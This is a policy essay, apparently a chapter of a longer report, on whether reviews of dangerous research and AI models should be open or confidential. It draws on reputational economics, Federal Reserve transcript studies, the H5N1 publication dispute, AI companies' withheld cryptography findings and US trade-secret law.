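People who disagree about how open a review should be often disagree about how an audience affects reviewers. Supporters of open meetings expect reviewers to prepare more carefully and argue more fairly when outsiders can hear them, while supporters of confidential review expect reviewers with an audience to keep their doubts to themselves. Publishing an account of a closed meeting is partly an attempt to get reviewers to prepare carefully and still voice their doubts, so the case for it also depends on how strong each effect is.

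### Better reasons or more posturing

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that officials owe the public reasons that the people affected could accept, and that having to speak in public pushes them to find such reasons. In a closed meeting, a member can back an experiment because an old colleague runs the laboratory, but in public the same member has to justify the experiment by its value for vaccines or disease surveillance.

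Jon Elster, a social theorist, added that this works even on insincere people, and called it the civilizing force of hypocrisy. A member who defends a friend's project by its value for vaccines must then face the question of whether the experiment would help anyone make one. The member will also look dishonest if they drop the argument when a rival's project passes the same test.

But Elster also thought that people find it harder to change their minds in front of an audience. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret, which one of them, George Mason, called "a proper precaution" against misrepresentation of unfinished work (Prat 2005, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*).

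In 2004 the political theorist Simone Chambers warned that a large audience makes arguments shallower, because speakers say what flatters it or makes them look firm. Chambers did not conclude that secrecy is better, since a closed group can settle on reasons that only its own members would accept. David Stasavage objects to public deliberation because a representative who wants to look loyal to constituents may back the policy those constituents favour even after learning that it is bad. According to the summary in Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, if reputation matters enough to the representative, the audience learns nothing from what the representative says.

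Both sides can be right about the same committee, because a reviewer may have a friend to favour and a reputation to protect.

### Why a reviewer might hide a danger

The economist Prat modelled an expert who cares about seeming able. In the model, publishing how decisions turned out helps the public, but publishing the decisions themselves can hurt it, because the expert may then ignore what they know and do what people expect of an able expert.

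This example follows the logic of Prat's paper but uses different numbers. Of every 100 projects reviewed, 70 are acceptable and 30 are too dangerous. Half of reviewers are able and always judge correctly. The other half are ordinary and judge correctly 60 per cent of the time. Nobody knows which kind a reviewer is, including the reviewer, so before any vote outsiders give each one a 0.50 chance of being able.

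Suppose first that the panel publishes every vote but nobody ever learns whether a project really was dangerous. If all reviewers vote honestly, outsiders can reason as follows:

1. An able reviewer votes "too risky" on exactly the 30 dangerous projects.
2. An ordinary reviewer votes "too risky" on 18 of the 30 dangerous projects (60 per cent) and, by mistake, on 28 of the 70 acceptable ones (40 per cent). That makes 46.
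3. Able and ordinary reviewers are equally common, so the chance that someone who votes "too risky" is able is 30 ÷ (30 + 46) = 0.39.
4. An able reviewer votes "acceptable" on 70 projects and an ordinary one on 42 + 12 = 54. The chance that someone who votes "acceptable" is able is 70 ÷ (70 + 54) = 0.56.

Ordinary reviewers raise so many false alarms that raising any alarm looks like a sign of poor judgment. A reviewer who has seen a real danger therefore loses standing by reporting it and gains standing by hiding it.

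Honest voting cannot last under these conditions. Once outsiders realise that everyone votes "acceptable", they learn nothing from a vote, and every reviewer's reputation stays at 0.50. The public is worse off, because an honest reviewer would, on average, be right about 80 projects in 100 and let 6 dangerous ones through, while a reviewer who always votes "acceptable" is right about 70 and lets all 30 dangerous ones through.

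Now suppose that outsiders later learn the truth about each project. A reviewer who has seen a danger can work out what each vote is worth:

1. The average reviewer sees danger in 38 projects out of 100. It is real in 24 of them (the 30 dangerous projects times 0.8, the average accuracy) and a false alarm in the other 14. The chance that this project is dangerous is 24 ÷ 38 = 0.63.
2. Able reviewers never make mistakes, so a reviewer whom events prove wrong drops to 0.
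3. Able reviewers are always right and ordinary ones are right 60 per cent of the time, so a reviewer whom events prove right rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.6) = 0.625.
4. Voting "too risky" is worth 0.63 × 0.625 = 0.39.
5. Voting "acceptable" is worth 0.37 × 0.625 = 0.23.

The reviewer now does better by being honest. This would hold even if publication were only likely, as long as the truth had more than about a 0.51 chance of coming out. Prat proves more generally that letting outsiders see the votes is safer when they are more likely to see the consequences. Prat therefore advises against revealing a decision before its consequences are known, and cites Sweden, where citizens can get the documents behind a public decision only after officials have carried it out.

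The outcomes of pathogen research rarely show whether a reviewer judged correctly. Nobody finds out what a refused experiment would have done, and a reckless experiment can easily end without an accident. Suppose that one reviewer's vote decides whether a project goes ahead, that a dangerous project causes a visible accident one time in a hundred, and that outsiders learn nothing else. A reviewer who hides the danger can then expect a reputation of 0.56, almost the same as if outcomes were never published, while one who reports it can expect 0.39. Reporting the danger would be better for the reviewer's reputation only if about 53 per cent or more of dangerous projects caused visible accidents.

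This gives governments another reason to publish the follow-up to a review. Inspection reports and accident records can show that a reviewer's fear was justified even if no outbreak occurs.

### What the example leaves out

The reviewers in the example care only about their reputation. A real reviewer who believed an experiment could start a pandemic would probably accept looking a little less clever. The model describes a pressure that some reviewers will resist.

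The pressure can also lead reviewers to refuse projects. If outsiders assumed that 70 projects in 100 were too dangerous, then by the same arithmetic "acceptable" would be the embarrassing vote, and reviewers would turn down safe and useful work. This may be the more realistic case after a pandemic that many people blame on a laboratory.

Publishing outcomes does not always restore honesty either. In Prat's example, restated for research review, half of all projects are dangerous. Able reviewers always recognise a dangerous project but can only guess about an acceptable one, and the other reviewers guess about both. A vote of "too risky" then never damages a reputation. It raises the estimated chance that the reviewer is able from a half to two thirds if the project proves dangerous, and leaves it at a half if not. A vote of "acceptable" drops it to zero if the project proves dangerous. Everyone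 therefore votes "too risky", and the panel is right half the time. If outsiders learned only whether each decision was right, and not what the decision was, reviewers would follow their own judgment and be right five times in eight.

The pressure to conform depends on reviewers being unsure of their own ability. According to Iaryczower and colleagues, theory predicts that experts who know how good they are may contradict what outsiders expect. For example, a famous virologist might enjoy being the only member to vote no.

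### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best real test comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its 19 participants are the seven Federal Reserve Board governors and the 12 regional reserve bank presidents. They meet in private eight times a year, and 12 of them vote.

Federal Reserve staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later all future ones, with a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Since members had not chosen the change and most had not expected it, economists can compare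 how the same people talked before and after they knew that outsiders would read their words.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee between 1989 and 1997 and recorded whether each member's spoken views agreed with Greenspan's proposal. Formal votes would have shown little, because members usually vote with the chair whatever they have said. Members voiced less dissent once they knew about the meeting transcripts. The working-paper version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reported this effect for opinions both on current interest rates and on which way policy should lean next.

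A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead because the economy also changed, and members may have had less to argue about. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) addressed this by comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Both groups faced the same economy, but publication should affect newcomers more because they had more of a reputation still to make. The study followed the 19 members serving in late 1993, from four years before the change to four years after it, and used software to count words and sort speech into topics.

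The study also analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the discussion of the economy, members present assessments they have spent weeks preparing, while in the policy debate they react to what the chair has just proposed. The table gives the change among newcomers relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

| | Discussion of the economy | Policy debate |
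|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | 48% more | 78% more |
| Separate statements | No clear change | 34% fewer |
| Questions asked | No clear change | 52% fewer |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |

Newcomers brought more data but took less part in the argument. Members as a whole changed in the same way. In the policy debate, the average member spoke 30 per cent more words but asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Woolley and Gardner, in *The effect of “sunshine” on policy deliberation*, asked whether openness made the committee reason worse. According to Hansen and colleagues, Woolley and Gardner also found less back-and-forth, with fewer speakers per 100 words.

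The evidence for a drop in disagreement is weaker than the evidence for a drop in questions. After 1993 the estimated chance that a newcomer would go along with Greenspan rose by 3.5 per cent relative to veterans, but the result lost statistical significance when Hansen and colleagues sorted speech into 70 topics instead of 40. They also found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans in the hand-coded record of dissent that Meade and Stasavage had used.

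To weigh better preparation against reduced debate, Hansen and colleagues measured influence in roughly the way a search engine ranks web pages. A member counted as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later took up the same topics. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 1.6 to 12.4 per cent, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. They do not claim that interest-rate policy improved, and influence is a poor measure of good judgment, since a newcomer could lead colleagues towards the wrong topic.

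Publication may also move the real argument out of the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The researchers' main results became stronger when they left out the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan, so private visits probably do not explain those results.

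### A newer and more favourable estimate

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate directly whether members gave better advice. Their January 2026 paper covers 5,570 individual recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Members disagreed with the final decision in 22 per cent of spoken recommendations but in only 7 per cent of formal votes. After 1993, disagreement with the chair fell from 29 per cent by about 10 percentage points among governors, and by about 4 points among the regional presidents.

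The paper then fits a model in which members differ in skill, in how much they value their reputation, and in whether they lean towards higher or lower rates. It estimates that publication made correct recommendations more likely overall and in recessions, but less likely in booms. The main reason is that members who wanted to look expert hid their leanings, so those on both sides took more moderate positions. Less disagreement can therefore mean less bias. Meade and Stasavage's finding is consistent with either reading.

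This is the strongest evidence that experts judge better when they are watched, but it has a serious weakness. The model uses staff forecasts and the members' own recommendations to infer whether the economy needed higher or lower rates. It does not check the advice against what happened afterwards. If publication made everyone wrong in the same direction, the model might not detect it.

The same paper also supports the worry that members play to an audience. After 1993, the regional presidents' recommendations followed unemployment in their own districts more closely. In the model, larger differences between regions led to more errors when members knew that outsiders would read the transcripts, but had no effect when they believed the meetings were secret. A review panel with members from universities, industry and local communities might have the same problem.

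### In the laboratory

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) tests a similar theory in an experiment. In the model, committee members receive private information, which is more accurate for some than for others, then discuss it and vote. Each wants a reputation for being well informed. The experiment compared three levels of transparency. As the model largely predicted, transparency made groups worse at pooling what their members knew, both in the discussion and in the vote.

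An experiment can establish cause more cleanly than the events of 1993, because the researchers control what each person knows and who is watching. The experiment is good evidence that an audience discourages people from sharing what they know. But the researchers give participants their information instead of having them study for weeks, so the experiment doesn't test whether an audience makes people learn more beforehand, which is the main benefit that Hansen and colleagues found.

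### Interest rates and rare dangers

Like research reviewers, rate-setters sit on small expert committees, read technical papers before meeting, care what their colleagues think of them, and have to agree on a decision without knowing how it will turn out. But four differences limit how far the Federal Reserve's experience applies to research review.

The most important difference is feedback. The FOMC makes eight decisions a year, and economists can compare its advice with later inflation and unemployment. The P3CO panel reviewed four projects in total, and outsiders have little chance of learning whether its members were right. By Prat's reasoning, reviewers should therefore feel more pressure than central bankers to give the expected answer if the public can see how each reviewer votes.

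Mistakes in reviewing dangerous research are also harder to reverse. If doubters stay silent and a committee makes a poor interest-rate decision, it can correct the decision at its next meeting. A panel that approves a dangerous virus experiment may not be able to undo the harm, so the same amount of conformity could do far more damage.

A third difference favours openness. Members of the FOMC have large research staffs and prepared thoroughly even when they thought nobody would read their words, so Iaryczower and colleagues think extra effort matters little at the Federal Reserve. Part-time reviewers probably have more room to improve, so an audience might do more for their preparation.

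FOMC members knew that nobody outside would read their words for five years, while the RAC debated in front of reporters. The Federal Reserve studies therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a live audience, which might keep people quieter than delayed publication does.

Confidential deliberation does not remove the pressure on reviewers either. Iaryczower and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that concern for reputation can distort votes even when the procedure is secret. Outsiders could not reward the P3CO panel's members for a well-prepared objection, but the members' superiors at HHS could still notice an inconvenient one.

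The Bank of England publishes only part of the record of its rate-setting meetings, which may suit a review panel better than publishing everything. Members usually debate freely on the first day and read out prepared statements on the second. In August 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues favour this because members have already done their thinking by the time they read a statement, while publishing the open debate could stifle it.

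A research panel could do something similar by publishing each member's written assessment and keeping their discussion private. The timing is difficult because Prat's model suggests waiting until the follow-up has shown something about the project, but people who want to challenge an approval need the assessments before the experiment begins. Publishing them unsigned before the experiment would protect members who raise an unpopular doubt, but it would also weaken the incentive to prepare, since nobody outside the panel would know whose work was careless.

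## Does discussing dangerous research in public help people misuse it?

If a panel publishes its reviewers' assessments before an experiment begins, critics can object in time, but people looking for a weapon can read the assessments too. HHS officials and critics of their pathogen panel both took this risk of misuse seriously. How seriously to take it depends on what a discussion reveals that a scientific paper on the same work would not.

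### What a meeting adds to a paper

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazards" for the risks of spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) divides them partly by the form the information takes. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are a data hazard. A general idea can be a hazard even without details. Once a capable team knows that a fission bomb is possible, it knows the effort is worthwhile and can work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that is already public. People who want to do harm have countless options to search through, so a discussion that singles out the most potent ones saves them much of the search.

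A panel that reviews proposals in public can reveal the plan for an experiment but not its results, such as the sequence of a virus that nobody has made yet. If the experiment goes ahead and the researchers publish in full, their paper will reveal the plan anyway, so the open meeting only discloses it earlier. But the meeting may also reveal information that the paper lacks. Researchers tend to focus on what their work could do for vaccines or disease surveillance, while reviewers have to ask how it could go wrong and who might misuse it. A record of the reviewers' discussion would collect the answers in one place.

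Refusals are a harder case. No paper follows, so the record of the meeting may be the only public trace of the idea, and readers can infer from the refusal that experts thought it could work.

### The two H5N1 papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. The virus rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*. The P3CO panel cleared later influenza projects from both laboratories.

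Fouchier called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Newspapers covered the story.

The US government asked the NSABB, its biosecurity advisers, to review the two manuscripts. The members reviewed them in private and unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH announced the advice on December 20, 2011, in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). NIH described the recommendations as non-binding, and the board had no legal power over either journal.

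Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that both journals had agreed in principle, provided that the government found a way to send the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. In January Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers suspended this kind of work for 60 days.

The advisers explained in *Science* on January 31, 2012, that they wanted the world to know H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare in case it did so naturally. They did not want the methods to circulate, because someone might use them to cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. According to Butler, they also feared that publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accident more likely.

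On February 16 and 17 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva to consider the same question. Scudellari noted in *Experts Debate H5N1 Research* that WHO kept out journalists and the public but released the list of participants. The participants read the full and redacted versions under tight security and decided that redaction would not work for these two papers. They thought knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. No organisation had a system for deciding who should receive the full text, and the participants doubted that the details would stay secret after going to laboratories in many countries. They also thought health agencies could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They favoured full publication after a delay.

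Two participants did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). They were Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the studies. Most of the 22 participants were influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that society should decide how safe is safe enough, not "experts who have a horse in the race". That is a fair criticism of the group's judgment on risks and benefits, but it has less force against their practical objections to redaction, which anyone could check by asking which agency would run the system.

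The NSABB met again in closed session on March 29 and 30, 2012. The members read revised manuscripts, questioned both authors and heard a classified security briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

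The majority and the six dissenters disagreed about what Fouchier's manuscript showed. The majority concluded that the viruses in the revised papers did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. It therefore concluded that the information would not help anyone cause harm in the near term. It also feared that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and stop cooperating. The dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses did appear to have both properties and that the paper would be directly useful for misuse. They also doubted that it would soon help surveillance, which was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread.

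The health secretary accepted the board's advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### What secrecy protected and what the dispute advertised

Redaction would have dealt only with the data hazard, because the board urged the journals to publish the idea that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. The journals kept the methods and the specific mutations out of general circulation for about half a year, but many influenza researchers had already seen the papers, as the biodefence expert Richard Ebright told Butler.

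The dispute drew far more attention to the work than two technical papers would normally receive. A *New York Times* editorial warned of "an engineered doomsday", according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that late attempts to impose secrecy can be counterproductive because they attract this kind of attention. A public outcry over whether to publish shows bad actors which approaches experts find most dangerous, and it rewards scientists who want notoriety or citations. Bostrom had earlier argued that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

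The board and the WHO group both met in private, so none of this publicity came from an open meeting. Fouchier's remarks started it, newspapers spread it, and the advisers added to it when they wrote in *Science* about a pandemic worse than that of 1918. A panel that closes its meetings but publishes its reasons can therefore create an attention hazard too. The security argument for closed meetings also counts against this middle position, unless the panel words its reasons carefully.

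The board worded its published findings carefully, giving the vote count and both sides' reasons without attributing any view to a named member or describing how to make either virus. HHS published nothing comparable about the P3CO reviews. Still, the findings may not fully explain the board's reversal. Kenneth Berns, a board member, later said the board had found redaction unworkable because there was no good international system for passing on the redacted details and "no agency was willing to take it on", as quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*. The findings present the reversal as a judgment about the science and call for such a system mainly for future cases.

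### Keeping to aims, risks and safeguards

Supporters of open review reply that a panel can discuss whether to approve an experiment without discussing how to do it. For example, reviewers can ask what the work is for, what would happen if the virus escaped, whether the laboratory has a good safety record, and who would respond to an accident. Inglesby, the Johns Hopkins critic of the P3CO panel, told NPR that more transparency would allow more discussion before the work started. In the same story, carried by KETR (2020), Kawaoka supported disclosing the review process as long as this did not compromise security measures or staff safety. A biosafety official at Kawaoka's university added that specific security requirements might have to stay secret.

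The advisers have discussed the general issues in public. Inglesby and Lipsitch both spoke at the NSABB's two-day meeting in January 2020, and NIH (2020) posted recordings, slides and minutes. But the board was discussing policy rather than reviewing a particular manuscript or proposal, which makes it much easier to stay general.

Opponents answer that general discussion can be dangerous too. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan learned that they considered such weapons useful and started its own programme. Later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin one. In both cases the information was general and included no method or named pathogen.

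These examples cast doubt on the claim that a discussion is safe if it leaves out technical details, but they are weaker evidence for closing review meetings. In both cases, a government's public stance towards a whole class of weapons attracted attention, and a government can hardly ban or prepare for something without mentioning it. Neither case shows that a panel's remarks about a particular experiment led anyone to try it. Bostrom's typology doesn't settle the question either, because it lists ways that information can do harm and explicitly leaves aside how common or serious they are.

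The danger also depends on who learns of the research. Lewis and colleagues point out that a sophisticated state can probably rediscover an easy idea, so publishing it does little harm and may help defenders. A larger number of less capable people may be unable to think of it themselves, and even an easy idea may be the one thing they lack. A public list of refused experiments would matter most for this second group. Many of them would still lack the skill, money and equipment to act on it, although that protection weakens as biotechnology gets cheaper.

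Secrecy can also lead to accidents. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could make smallpox resistant to vaccines in the same way. The Australian government thought it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox, while others still thought it should never have been published.

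### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a recent case outside biology, two AI companies announced a danger but withheld almost all the details. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the US government. The companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

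They did disclose that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged a faster move for national security systems.

In Bostrom's terms, the companies withheld the data and released the idea. A capable adversary now knows that there is something to find and roughly where. The announcement was still reasonable because defenders could act on it without knowing the method. They can replace the vulnerable cryptography, and standards for its replacement already exist. After the H5N1 papers, governments could improve surveillance and vaccines, but they had no comparable way to remove the underlying vulnerability.

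The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported responsible disclosure when defenders need time to assess a threat and respond, but objected to slowing the research itself. Cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. Goldwasser also argued that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has an interest in calling for more cryptography, but the joint statement cites the same argument with approval.

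A smaller difference is that Goldwasser wanted the cryptographic research community to take part in the coordination, along with the companies and the security agencies, while the joint statement mentions only consultation with the government. Without seeing the methods, outside cryptographers cannot check the assurance that the post-quantum standards are unaffected. The public also has no account of how officials and companies decided what to reveal.

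The companies' silence had already aroused suspicion. In October, Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, noticed that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the large collection of mathematical papers that OpenAI had just released. By late November, people were openly speculating that the companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, reported this speculation and gave a reason to doubt it, but the speculation was correct. The official announcements also caused alarm. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

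Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently, publishing in July two attacks that its model had found, one on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected any system in use. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme, Birch reports, so publication removed a weak candidate before anyone depended on it. A review body could similarly publish details when no system in use is at risk and withhold them otherwise.

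### Delayed release

Delaying publication works best when the danger is temporary. Once banks, governments and websites have replaced the vulnerable cryptography, publishing the method will do much less harm, although old messages that someone has copied and stored may still be readable. The companies have not set a date for publishing their methods, but they could tie it to progress in replacing the cryptography.

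A fixed delay suits pathogen research less well than monetary policy. The Federal Reserve's five-year wait protects candour, but a method for enhancing a virus may be more dangerous after five years. Lewis and colleagues warn that information can become more hazardous as the techniques needed to use it get cheaper. It would make more sense to release the details when a vaccine or treatment becomes available, or after a fresh review.

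Withholding information until a treatment exists can also fail, because scientists may need that information to develop the treatment. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known antitoxin. But the restriction also limited how many laboratories could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, they found that existing antitoxins did work, according to Lewis and colleagues. The restriction had delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

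The delay in the H5N1 case gave the researchers time to clarify their results and the advisers time to hear new evidence, and most of the advisers then changed their minds. A delay of a few months can therefore help correct a hasty judgment, even if it does not reduce the hazard.

### Split sessions

A panel could also discuss aims, risks and safeguards in public and methods in private. This division is hard to keep, since a reviewer may stray into methods while answering a question and nobody can recall a live webcast. Members could submit technical questions in writing beforehand, as the RAC's members did for other reasons, and staff could check a recording before releasing it.

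Closing a session can create an attention hazard. If a panel met in private only for its most worrying cases, the agenda would show outsiders which projects those were, much as the gap in OpenAI's papers did. The panel could avoid this by scheduling a private session for every case. But this would make the meetings more secret than most cases require, and panels might gradually move awkward subjects into the private session. FACA could also make routine private sessions difficult, because it allows meetings to be closed only on narrow grounds.

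Reviewing the work early would help more than either remedy. Lewis and colleagues, like the NSABB in 2012, want scientists to identify hazards before the research begins rather than when a manuscript is ready. Before there are results to dispute, reviewers and researchers can agree on what to publish and who will receive the rest. Reviewers and researchers would still need the system for sharing sensitive details that was missing in 2012.

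The ITPRB should also publish its reasons for approvals and refusals at different times. Researchers will usually publish approved work anyway, so giving the reasons for approval before the work starts adds little hazard. The reasons for refusals are less urgent and more revealing, so the ITPRB could leave them for its yearly report and group them by the criterion that the proposals failed, without describing any single experiment.

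## How much do commercial secrets need to be hidden?

Reviewers also keep material private to protect companies from their competitors. This concern should be considered separately, because a leaked production method loses a company money, while a leaked method for making a weapon can harm people who had no part in the research. Yet US law protects commercial secrets more firmly. An official can go to prison for publishing a company's production process but may break no secrecy law by publishing an unclassified way to make a virus more dangerous.

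### What counts as a secret

FOIA's exemption for business information covers trade secrets and a wider category, confidential commercial or financial information. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., limited the term "trade secret" in FOIA cases to "a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that someone uses to make a product and has developed through innovation or substantial effort. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, courts have applied this definition to drug formulas, manufacturing processes, and the blueprints of an aircraft first built in 1935. An airbag's features and performance do not qualify, because they describe the finished product rather than how the company makes it.

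By the same reasoning, a method for training an AI model could be a trade secret, but the model's score on a test of hacking ability probably could not. Academic researchers have a weaker claim to trade secrecy than companies do. A court held in 2004 that a noncommercial scientist's research design is not a trade secret, which weakens part of HHS's argument for protecting the intellectual property of the virologists it reviewed. A professor who has applied for patents and founded a company has a stronger claim.

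To fall into the wider category, information must be commercial or financial, come from a person or company outside the agency, and be privileged or confidential. Courts usually read "commercial" broadly. One court let the government withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme, and an agency could use that precedent to withhold its list of pending cases. But in 2023 the D.C. appeals court ruled that the information itself must be commercial, and that it is not enough for its release to have commercial consequences. An agency could cite that ruling against a developer whose only objection was that a bad safety finding would hurt sales.

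The requirement that information come from outside the agency may matter more for AI. If government staff test a model, the scores are arguably the agency's own work and so outside the exemption. The developer could reply that the scores only reveal facts about a product it supplied in confidence, and a court would have to decide.

Officials can usually choose whether to use a FOIA exemption, but the Trade Secrets Act limits that choice for business information. The Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets unless another law authorises it. It also covers a company's operations, style of work and income. An offender can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison. For decades the D.C. appeals court treated the Act as at least as broad as FOIA's exemption for confidential business information, so officials had to withhold whatever the exemption allowed them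 to withhold. An official who thinks the public ought to know something therefore needs a statute or valid regulation that already permits disclosure.

### The Supreme Court widens the exemption

From 1974 the D.C. court treated business information that companies had to submit as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause "substantial competitive harm" or make it harder for the government to obtain such information later. Other courts adopted versions of this test. The dispute that ended the test began when a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store had taken in food stamps each year from 2005 to 2010. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the sales figures.

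The trial judge heard two days of evidence. Government witnesses explained that rivals could use the figures to choose sites for new stores and to estimate a competitor's total sales. The newspaper called no fact witnesses and argued that any harm would be small. The judge found that disclosure could do some harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release the figures.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2019. Justice Gorsuch (2019) wrote for the majority in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that FOIA does not mention competitive harm and that "confidential" means private or secret. Information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is required. The vote was 6 to 3, according to SCOTUSblog's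 *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, and the three justices who dissented in part would have required proof of some harm.

The test now depends on how a company behaves rather than on how disclosure would affect it. A developer that publishes nothing about its models has a stronger claim to confidentiality than one that regularly publishes test results, so the ruling gives lawyers a reason to advise against voluntary disclosure.

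Harm still matters in many courts because of FOIA's 2016 foreseeable-harm rule. The Department of Justice reports that judges disagree about what counts as harm when the information comes from a business. The federal appeals court in New York looks for harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, while a federal trial court in California has held that the loss of privacy is enough. According to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), another trial court let the Department of Agriculture withhold documents Tyson Foods had submitted to win approval for a "climate-friendly" beef label in August 2026, but only after finding that release would foreseeably cause competitive harm.

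Agencies can avoid much of this argument by telling companies in advance what they will publish. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that information loses its confidentiality when a company submits it after being told it will be published. An AI review body could announce from the start that it will publish whether each model passed a fixed list of safety tests, and developers could not later claim that those results were confidential. If it instead promised secrecy and later considered publishing, developers could hold it to the promise.

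This works less well when companies can refuse to take part. In 1992 the D.C. appeals court ruled on safety reports that a nuclear industry institute had voluntarily given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It held that information a company volunteers is confidential if the company would not normally release it. The reason is that a company may stop sharing information if it expects publication. That is a serious argument for keeping a voluntary review of AI models confidential, but it is much weaker once a law compels developers to take part.

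### Companies at the RAC

Gene technology helps show how much secrecy companies need, because the RAC normally debated experiments in public and companies still brought it their plans. Around 1980 it made an exception to public debate for industrial production. NIH's guidelines at the time barred most cultures of more than ten litres unless the NIH director approved them on the committee's advice. Companies that hoped to make human insulin in bacteria, such as Eli Lilly, needed far larger cultures.

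The guidelines did not bind companies without NIH funding, so NIH had to persuade them to comply. The 1980 revision let companies mark the parts of a submission they considered proprietary, and NIH promised to consult them before releasing any of those parts. A company could also ask NIH, before submitting information, whether FOIA would require its release. The committee discussed the companies' large-scale proposals in closed meetings.

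Bacterial strains and fermentation equipment closely fit the legal idea of a trade secret, so the companies had a good claim to some privacy. But a leak from large-scale production could release the most material, and people living near a factory had more reason to know about its containment than its yields. The RAC could have discussed containment in public and production in private. By the mid-1980s the guidelines left the review of most large-scale work to institutions' own biosafety committees, so the RAC had less need for closed sessions.

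In gene therapy the committee could debate a trial in public without revealing the manufacturing process, because sponsors could strike out proprietary details beforehand.

### Side effects as commercial secrets

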